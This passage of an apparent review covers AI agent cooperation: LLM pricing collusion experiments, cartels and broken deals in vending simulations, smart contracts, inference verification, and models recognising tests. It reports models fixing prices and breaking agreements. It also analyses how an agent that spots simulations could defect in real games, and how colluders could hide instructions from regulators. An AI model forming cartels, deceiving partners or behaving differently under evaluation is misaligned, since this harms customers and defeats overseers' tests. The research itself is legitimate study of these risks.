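The main weakness is that learning is slow. In a typical setting, it took about 850,000 rounds, or eight years if prices change every five minutes. Profits began to rise much earlier, however. Firms could also train their software in simulations first, but the rematching result suggests that this training would only partly carry over to a real competitor.

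### Simulated markets with language models

Language models don't need this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent saw up to 100 past rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or of the competitor being a language model.

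Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, and prices ended up above the competitive level under both. The first prompt, which included a warning against actions that "undermine profitability", brought profits close to the monopoly level. The second, which included a note that a seller who undercuts its competitor will usually sell more, led to lower prices. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the first prompt, the average price was 1.79 and profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

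The agents rarely wrote about price wars in their notes, and when they did, it was nearly always about avoiding one. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by a similar amount. So the notes influence prices, but the effect is modest, and part of it may come from deleting the other notes.

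The agents showed some reciprocity, but it looks weak. With the first prompt, an agent's price was about 1 cent higher if its competitor had charged 10 cents more in the previous round. With the second prompt, the difference was about a fifth of a cent. When Fish and colleagues had an agent with one prompt compete against an agent with the other, the agent whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more than its competitor, although it might have earned still more by matching the higher price.

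Shared training is a serious alternative explanation because both agents ran on the same model. Fish and colleagues ruled out one version, in which the agents learn about each other through updates to the model, because the queries never entered its training data. But GPT-4 may have learned from business texts that price wars are bad. Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones also left prices almost unchanged (1.69 on average with or without the instruction), whereas the theory of repeated games predicts that impatience lowers prices.

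In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well high prices persist when sellers differ. Most of their agents ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" agents to maximise it over a short one.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
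| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

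The drop when sellers have unequal data fits reciprocity, because a seller that can't see a price cut can't punish it. The low prices against Q-learners suggest that similar design also helps sellers keep prices high. The pairing of a larger and a smaller model is weaker evidence about the effect of design, because two models from the same family would still share much of their training.

Bichler and colleagues showed that the way a firm connects a model to the market can matter as much as the model. In their market, the cheapest seller won every customer. Agents that saw their competitor's past prices and set a new price each round kept prices high when they played copies of themselves. Other agents received a summary of past results and chose a probability for each price, which the software used to set their prices for the next 25 rounds. When these agents played copies of themselves, their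 prices moved towards the competitive price, so shared training alone can't explain the high prices.

When Bichler and colleagues had agents with different set-ups compete, one agent sometimes kept returning to a high price while the other learned to charge slightly less. Both prices could stay above cost despite the regular undercutting. This differs from tit for tat, because the undercut seller often raised its price again instead of retaliating.

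They also found high prices without reciprocity. UCB, a simple learning algorithm that favours options it has tried less often, kept prices near the maximum when it played a copy of itself. It learned only from its own profits, not from the competitor's price, so it couldn't have been responding directly to price cuts. The two copies may have tried the same prices at the same time, and so rarely discovered how much they could gain by undercutting.

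Agents can also collude without agreeing on a price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that sold several products divided the market by concentrating on different products.

### Simulated markets where agents can talk

In most of those experiments, agents could communicate only through their choices. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run small businesses, lets several models email one another in Vending-Bench Arena, where each manages its own vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes the single-seller version, which scores a model by how much money it has at the end of the year.

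Futurism reported that in one Arena test, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often than earlier models. The trend reversed with Claude Fable 5, which was the only model to propose price-fixing in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap this large would still appear by chance about one time in ten.

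In a simulated vending contest in summer 2026, AI models readily made agreements and broke them. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), Sol cut its own price to $2.14 once the others agreed, giving up one cent per bottle for a chance to win most of the customers. TechFeed, also relaying TechCrunch, counts 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

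These models came from three companies, so neither shared training at one company nor a common supplier can fully explain the cartels. The cartels were explicit agreements, and at least some lacked a punishment strong enough to hold them together. Researchers could block the emails to see how much the agreements mattered, then test for reciprocity by forcing one agent to break a deal and watching the others' prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the results don't prove Opus 5 would behave the same way in a live business.

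Similar messages appear in *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a LessWrong post about simulated auctions. One seller, whose cost was $65, proposed a minimum price of $66 and told the others to "avoid undercutting". The post's examples are among the messages that scored highest for illegality, so they show that models can propose price-fixing but not how often they do.

Buyers might also use agents, which could make cartels harder to sustain. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market where customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, negotiate and pay, and other agents represent the businesses. Its designers built it to measure how much people gain from such markets and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias. Researchers could also use it to test whether buyers' agents defeat a cartel by shopping around.

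### Real markets

Automated pricing is already common. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found over a third of vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing. Language models also set prices for seven real vending machines described in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), but the machines were in different companies' offices, so they provide little evidence about competition.

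The best-known field study is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, on German petrol stations. They had no list of which stations used pricing software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. According to a summary by Keppo and colleagues, profit margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted the software.

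This pattern is good evidence that the software affected competition. If it only helped stations predict demand, a station that adopted alone should have gained too. But the pattern could have come from either reciprocity or a common supplier whose software gave competing stations similar advice. Local demand or something else might also have changed in the places where every station adopted, and some of the inferred adoption dates may be wrong. One could learn more by comparing competitors that shared a supplier with those that didn't, and by checking how each station responds when a rival cuts its price for reasons unrelated to costs.

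More recent evidence covers many industries but is less informative about the cause. Adams and colleagues (2026), whom Fish and colleagues cite, found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI had grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. The faster markup growth could reflect collusion, but AI might also help firms charge more to customers who are willing to pay more, or successful firms might be more likely to adopt AI.

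The clearest common-supplier case is the US Justice Department's action against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to Keppo and colleagues, the department targeted information-sharing as a way for competitors to coordinate. They see their result on unequal data as support for this theory. The support is indirect, because their experiment varied how much sellers could see of each other's past prices, whereas a common supplier can combine private data from many clients and advise them all. Landlords who follow that advice could end up charging high rents without responding to one another.

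Language models could create a similar problem if competing sellers use the same model or copy the same pricing prompt. Fish and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT Store, where users share customised versions of ChatGPT, already offers pricing assistants. Asking the model whether it will collude doesn't help much, since ChatGPT told them it wouldn't. They also quote a May 2026 speech in which a senior Justice Department official warned companies that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

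Regulators have one advantage over investigators of human cartels because, as Calvano and colleagues point out, they could obtain a firm's pricing software and test it in a simulation of its market. They could force a price cut to look for punishment, then swap in a different competitor to see whether the high prices depend on a particular partner or supplier. For language models, the findings of Bichler and colleagues imply that the test would have to reproduce the whole set-up, including the data the model receives and how often it sets prices.

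Outside pricing, OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR reported coordination between AI agents in an August 2026 incident. Duclaux and colleagues note that some of this coordination appeared to go against the agents' individual interests, so shared training or a shared goal seems a more likely explanation than reciprocity.

### Smart contracts as program games

Smart contracts are the closest thing to a program game in everyday use. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. Anyone can read the code, it runs as written, and it can hold and pay out money. Two sellers could each deposit money in a contract that gives one seller's deposit to the other if the first breaks their agreement, so neither would have to trust the other or go to court.

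Some of the program-game theorems apply fairly directly to smart contracts. On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for them, one contract can check a digital fingerprint of another's code, which is enough to build something like CliqueBot. But a matching fingerprint doesn't fully guarantee how a contract will behave, because some contracts pass their decisions to other code that the owner can replace. Users also pay for every step of computation, which makes long simulations and proof searches expensive. And a contract can't get information about the outside world by itself, so for the firms testing each other's software, someone would still have to enter whether a report was thorough.

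Public code could also make collusion easier. Salcedo (2015) argued that optimised pricing algorithms will inevitably collude. Calvano and colleagues object that the argument assumes each algorithm can periodically decode the others while they stay unchanged. This assumption is doubtful for private software, but it reasonably fits smart contracts whose code can't be replaced.

An agent that can commit can also extract gains from others. Suppose that, under the running payoffs, A is first to publish a contract, which commits A to cooperate if B cooperates and pays A 1.9, and to defect otherwise. If B accepts, B gets 3 − 1.9 = 1.1 and A gets 4.9. If B refuses, B gets at most 1. B therefore does better by accepting, even though A takes nearly all the gains from cooperation. A smart contract can thus provide the commitment that Press and Dyson's extortion strategies need against a reasoning opponent.

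B's best defence is to publish first, with a contract that rejects any such payment. If both players publish extortionate contracts at once, neither pays and both get 1. The ability to commit can thus lead to a race to commit first, or to no agreement.

Agents can make conditional offers of this kind without a blockchain. TechFeed reports that in the summer 2026 vending contest, Opus 5 set up a wholesale business and offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. An observer could read such a condition in a smart contract's code and see that the cooperation was reciprocal by design, but when agents make the offer in private emails, the condition may be visible only to the parties.

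## Which assumptions of the test games hold for deployed systems

Program games model smart contracts unusually well, but they are a poor model of an AI agent that runs on another company's servers, partly because the agent's code is hidden. Test games also differ from deployment in other ways.

### The code that runs

A program that simulates its opponent or proves things about it needs the opponent's real code. If a firm shows its partner one program and runs another, it can get 5 while the partner gets 0. Even FairBot can't prevent this, because its proof would be about the wrong program.

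A firm that builds its agent on a commercial model may also not know exactly what it is running. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists changes a provider could make to save money, such as substituting a smaller model, dropping part of the context or cutting the reasoning budget. If the provider makes such changes only occasionally, customers can't detect them from the text they receive.

One remedy is hardware attestation, in which a secure chip measures the software on a machine and signs the result so that a distant party can check it. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), attestation can cover the model's weights and the software around them, but an agent's capabilities need to be attested as well as its hardware. Song objects that the distant party must also trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and that the method works only on certain chips.

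Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a chip maker, but the strongest ones are slow. *DiFR* (2025) reports that the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass (the computation behind a single token) of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token reply would take more than 18 days. Faster methods accept weaker guarantees or check less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the time to check a proof from 2.36 seconds to 12 milliseconds by no longer relying on cryptographic assumptions alone. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports adding less than 1% to the provider's running time for Llama 2.

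*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) checks only a sample of a model's layers, and includes one run with a 70-billion-parameter model. It also points out that such proofs usually apply to a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, which may give different answers from the version the provider advertises.

Song's method checks random pieces of the computation that the provider actually ran, allowing for rounding. Producing one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds. With the default settings, a provider can get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. If half is wrong, each check misses the fault with probability 1/2, so 105 checks all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would have less than a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of success. Lowering the limit on wrong computation to 10% requires 691 checks instead of 105, so a proof takes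 about 6.6 times as much work.

This protects well against a provider that wants to save money, but it isn't enough for a program game, where a single word can determine whether an agent cooperates. Song doesn't guarantee catching a provider that runs the full model and then alters a few words. The proof also keeps the agent's instructions secret, so a partner could confirm that they hadn't changed without learning whether they tell the agent to skimp.

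Identity systems solve the easier problem of establishing who sent a message. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), each agent signs its requests with a private key, which keeps out anyone without credentials. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) object in *AI Identity* that every current system authenticates the "container" and not the model weights, the instructions or the next action. For example, agents that use Google's A2A protocol publish a card describing their own skills, and no third party checks it. Otsuka and colleagues also mention a proposal to include a fingerprint of the model in its identity document, so that changing the model would invalidate the identity, but someone could still manipulate the agent's reasoning through the text it reads.

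AI agents are only beginning to sign their requests cryptographically. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that only ChatGPT Agent did so at the end of 2025. That count may be out of date, since the security vendor CHEQ reports that in May and June 2026 Shopify and Google announced signing for some of their automated traffic.

Repetition and reputation only require an agent to recognise a partner or look up its record. Signed identities are enough for this, so firms don't need to solve the harder problem of verifying code for these purposes. But an agent that cheats could escape its bad record by creating a new key, so a platform would have to make new identities expensive or tie each one to a registered firm.

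### Agents that recognise tests

Some agreements depend on testing an agent's behaviour instead of reading its code. ε-grounded FairBot simulates its opponent, a similarity score may come from two models' answers to a questionnaire, and a regulator might run a seller's pricing software in a simulated market. These tests can fail if an agent behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

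In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether conversations came from tests or from real use, using 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. The models' AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, was between 0.76 and 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest, so later models may do better still.

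To see what such scores could mean for an agreement, consider again the opponent that exploits ε-grounded FairBot by cooperating whenever it recognises a simulation, which it does with probability d. If it also mistakes a fraction f of real games for simulations, full cooperation is its best choice only if

3(1 − ε)(1 − d) ≥ 2(1 − f).

With ε and f both at 0.1, the opponent gains by defecting if d is above 1/3. If a model's ratings of tests and of real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.76 corresponds to a d of about 39% at this f, and an AUROC of 0.89 to about 67%. Even the weakest models in the study would then recognise enough simulations to gain by defecting.

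This calculation assumes that a partner's simulation is as easy to recognise as a public benchmark, which may not be true. Li and colleagues showed the models whole transcripts and asked whether they were tests, whereas a deployed agent would have to notice a test unprompted. They therefore treat their scores as an upper bound on how well models recognise tests in deployment, although the scores could be too low if a model hid what it recognised. Some of the apparent skill may come from the choice of transcripts, since all the models they compared rated real conversations written by one Claude model as the least test-like.

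Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to test recognition changed models' safety-relevant behaviour, though recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between tests and real use in all six models it studied. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

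For the two firms whose agents test each other's software, the danger is that B's agent works thoroughly on trial jobs and skimps on the rest. As with other undetectable deviations, more trial jobs wouldn't help. Firm A would do better to check real jobs, for example by planting a few known faults in the software it sends and seeing whether B's reports mention them. B's agent couldn't then save effort by recognising trial jobs, though it might learn to recognise planted faults. Most buyers currently have much less evidence, since the Index found no public information about third-party testing for 23 of its 30 agents.

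### Payoffs and dispositions

Each threshold for cooperation depends on the payoffs, including the partner's. Suppose firm B's software is good enough that B gets 2 instead of 1 when both agents skimp. Against grim trigger, B then needs a δ of at least 2/3 to cooperate, but A, using the payoffs from the running example, calculates that 1/2 is enough. At δ = 0.6, A expects B to cooperate, but B gets more by defecting (8) than by cooperating (7.5).

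Deployed agents rarely receive a table of payoffs, even for their own side. The Index counts the ability to handle vague instructions as part of being an agent. An agent told to "get our software tested at a reasonable price" has to decide for itself how much its firm values a good relationship, and its training influences that decision.

An agent that knows the payoffs won't necessarily pursue them. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) gave models a choice between answering an easy question for 0.35 points and giving up k points to discover a hidden danger in another agent's task. Investigating always led to team success, worth 1 point in total, of which the agent received a share α. A self-interested agent should therefore investigate only if α is above 0.35 + k. With k at 0.10, it would need more than 45% of the credit, although the team gains whenever it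 investigates.

GPT-5.6 Sol behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts, switching within 0.013 of the right share on average. Claude Opus 4.8 investigated in 46% of the cases where investigating earned fewer points, and Claude Fable 5 in 98%, although both had correctly identified the higher-scoring action every time. In their written reasons, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. Malenfant concludes that understanding payoffs, pursuing them and being willing to cooperate are separate properties.

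However, Fable 5 was not reliably generous. When its partners were other models instead of fixed scripts, it investigated 56% of the time at no cost, 6% of the time at a cost of 0.15, and never at a cost of 0.40. A partner relying only on the first experiment would have predicted this behavior badly.

Experiments that tell agents to maximise points are therefore a good guide to agents like Sol that have a clear goal, but not to agents whose trained dispositions fill in a vague one. These dispositions may produce cooperation that the theory doesn't predict, but may also disappear when the situation or wording changes. Firms could measure how their own agents respond as costs vary, using the instructions those agents will have in deployment. They could also choose mechanisms that tolerate errors in estimating payoffs. If an agent must pay its partner 3 for skimping, thorough work is the better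 choice whenever skimping would otherwise gain less than 3. The firms then need only a rough upper limit on the gain from skimping, though the agent still has to care about the payment.

### Two programs that each insist

Bargaining problems, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, have several good outcomes, and the players disagree about which is best. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting, which takes place only if both choose the same slot.

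| | B picks slot 1 | B picks slot 2 | B picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picks slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A picks slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A picks slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A expects B to submit a program that picks slot 1 if A's program always picks slot 1, and picks slot 2 otherwise. A's best choice is then to submit "always slot 1". If B expects the reverse from A, B submits "always slot 2". The programs pick different slots and both players get 0, even though each program can read the other perfectly. Reading code doesn't help because each player chose its program based on a mistaken belief about the other's.

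### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain so that every player does at least as well as before, however the agents would otherwise have played. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer explain the idea with the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert and send representatives to decide what to do.

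1. By default, each representative does whatever seems best for its country. It raises an army, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one, and then either demands the desert or only defends its existing territory. If both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.
2. Each country instead tells its representative not to raise an army, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. This instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one.
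3. The representatives now face a game with the same structure as before, so they should make demands in exactly the cases where they would have made them with armies.
4. If they would have gone to war, they now have a harmless clash of demands. In every other case, both countries do at least as well as before.

The countries have to trust that their representatives will treat two games with the same structure alike, but they don't have to estimate the chance of war or agree on a fair division of the desert. If a representative cares about the real consequences and knows that the clash is harmless, it may make more demands than before, and the change is no longer safe.

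DiGiovanni and colleagues built a similar idea into programs that can renegotiate. Each program first predicts the result if both followed their original strategies. If that result would be wasteful, as when each assistant sticks to its own slot, the program checks whether the other can also renegotiate and would accept the same improvement. If so, both switch to it, for example by choosing slot 3, which gives each a payoff of 1. If not, both follow their original strategies, so a program loses nothing by being open to renegotiation as long as the other side doesn't punish it for that.

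The players could still disagree about which improvement to accept. In a more flexible version, each program names a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on how the other program chooses its own set. A fixed rule then picks an outcome from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player is willing to accept enough outcomes to guarantee both a minimum payoff. This minimum is what a player gets in the efficient outcome it likes least. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. In the meeting example, the minimum is 1 each, the same as a player gets by giving in completely. A coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would give them 2 each on average, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will agree to it.

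The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda raises several objections. If failed bargaining does less harm, agents may make larger demands from the start. An agent could guard against this by taking part only if its partner would have made the same demands had the agent not taken part. But the agent would then have to verify what its partner would have done in that case, which is much harder than verifying what the partner did.

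The result also depends on players not expecting punishment for being willing to renegotiate. The Center thinks the more flexible program needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The timing of commitments also matters, because two AI systems might each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either learned that the other had done the same. No division would then satisfy both demands.

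Researchers are trying to weaken some of these requirements. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements that rely on commitments the players can verify only afterwards. This would suit proofs of computation that arrive after an agent has acted. Another idea is to give an agent's successor a new "surrogate" goal that it cares about slightly more than the original, so that threats target the new goal instead. Partners might then need to verify only the change of goal, but the Center suspects that this change must happen before any other bargaining commitment.

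The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that hasty commitments could prevent this. It has found that current models mostly reason poorly about them. Firms deploying agents now could use a simpler safeguard, such as agreeing in advance to toss a coin or use an arbitrator if their agents reach a deadlock.

### People outside the game

Counting cooperation as success in an experiment means assuming that it harms nobody outside the game. Under the running example's payoffs, mutual cooperation raises the players' combined payoff from 2 to 6. If outsiders lose more than 4 as a result, as they might when two shops keep prices high, cooperation does more harm than good. None of the programs in this literature takes outsiders' losses into account.

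Tools that make agents transparent to each other can support both useful agreements and cartels. Attestation could let two firms' agents rely on each other's work, or let two sellers confirm that neither will cut prices. Proofs that hide an agent's instructions pose a particular danger because two colluding sellers could show each other their instructions privately, then use the proofs to confirm that those instructions were still in force, without customers or regulators learning what they contained. Disclosing the instructions to an overseer as well as to the partner would make this harder but reduce privacy somewhat.

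Tewolde argues that researchers should ask who gains and who loses from cooperation, and proposes a "mechanism card" for each cooperation mechanism. AI companies already publish model cards, which describe a model's purpose, test results and limitations. A mechanism card would list the infrastructure a mechanism needs, its formal guarantees, the version that researchers tested, its results and any safety failures they saw.

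A card for contracts, for instance, would list automatic payment as a requirement and report both the high average score in CoopEval and the losses of models that used contracts badly. It would also need to state that no customers or other outsiders took part in those games, so that a platform designer could see that the score gives no evidence about collusion. A card can't establish that a mechanism is safe, and its value would depend on whether anyone had looked for harm to outsiders before publishing it.

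### Simple games and realistic ones

The best argument for simple games is that they can reveal why a team succeeds, which success in a realistic setting can hide. Malenfant used an automatic method to improve the prompt for Muse Spark 1.1, one of the models in the hidden-danger game. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, but the rate at which agents investigated fell from 51% to 0.3%. The agents had instead learned to avoid the option with the highest visible value, which was always the dangerous one. When Malenfant changed this pattern, success fell to 12.5% in one version and zero in another. In a real deployment, the team would have appeared to cooperate perfectly until the pattern changed.

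Critch and colleagues give a theoretical reason for starting with small games. Even experts have mispredicted how two short, fully specified programs will interact. If designers can't foresee the result of one such game, there is little reason to assume that they will choose programs in equilibrium, and even less to assume that they can predict a market full of agents.

The opposing argument is that a simple game may leave out the factors that determine results in deployed systems. In CoopEval, for instance, payments were automatic, so agents could not break their contracts. Most test games also assume that the players are independent, but the Index found that most agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Tewolde accepts that the current games are stylised and plans tests with longer tasks, incomplete information and simulated markets.

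This objection is more serious for successes than for failures. An agent that recognises a good contract in a small table of payoffs may still miss one in thirty pages of legal text, while an agent that fails with the table will probably fail with the text too. Researchers could learn where cooperation breaks down by relaxing one assumption at a time within the same game. They might first hide the partner's payoffs, then delay the proof of what code it ran, then add a customer who is made worse off by the agents' agreement.
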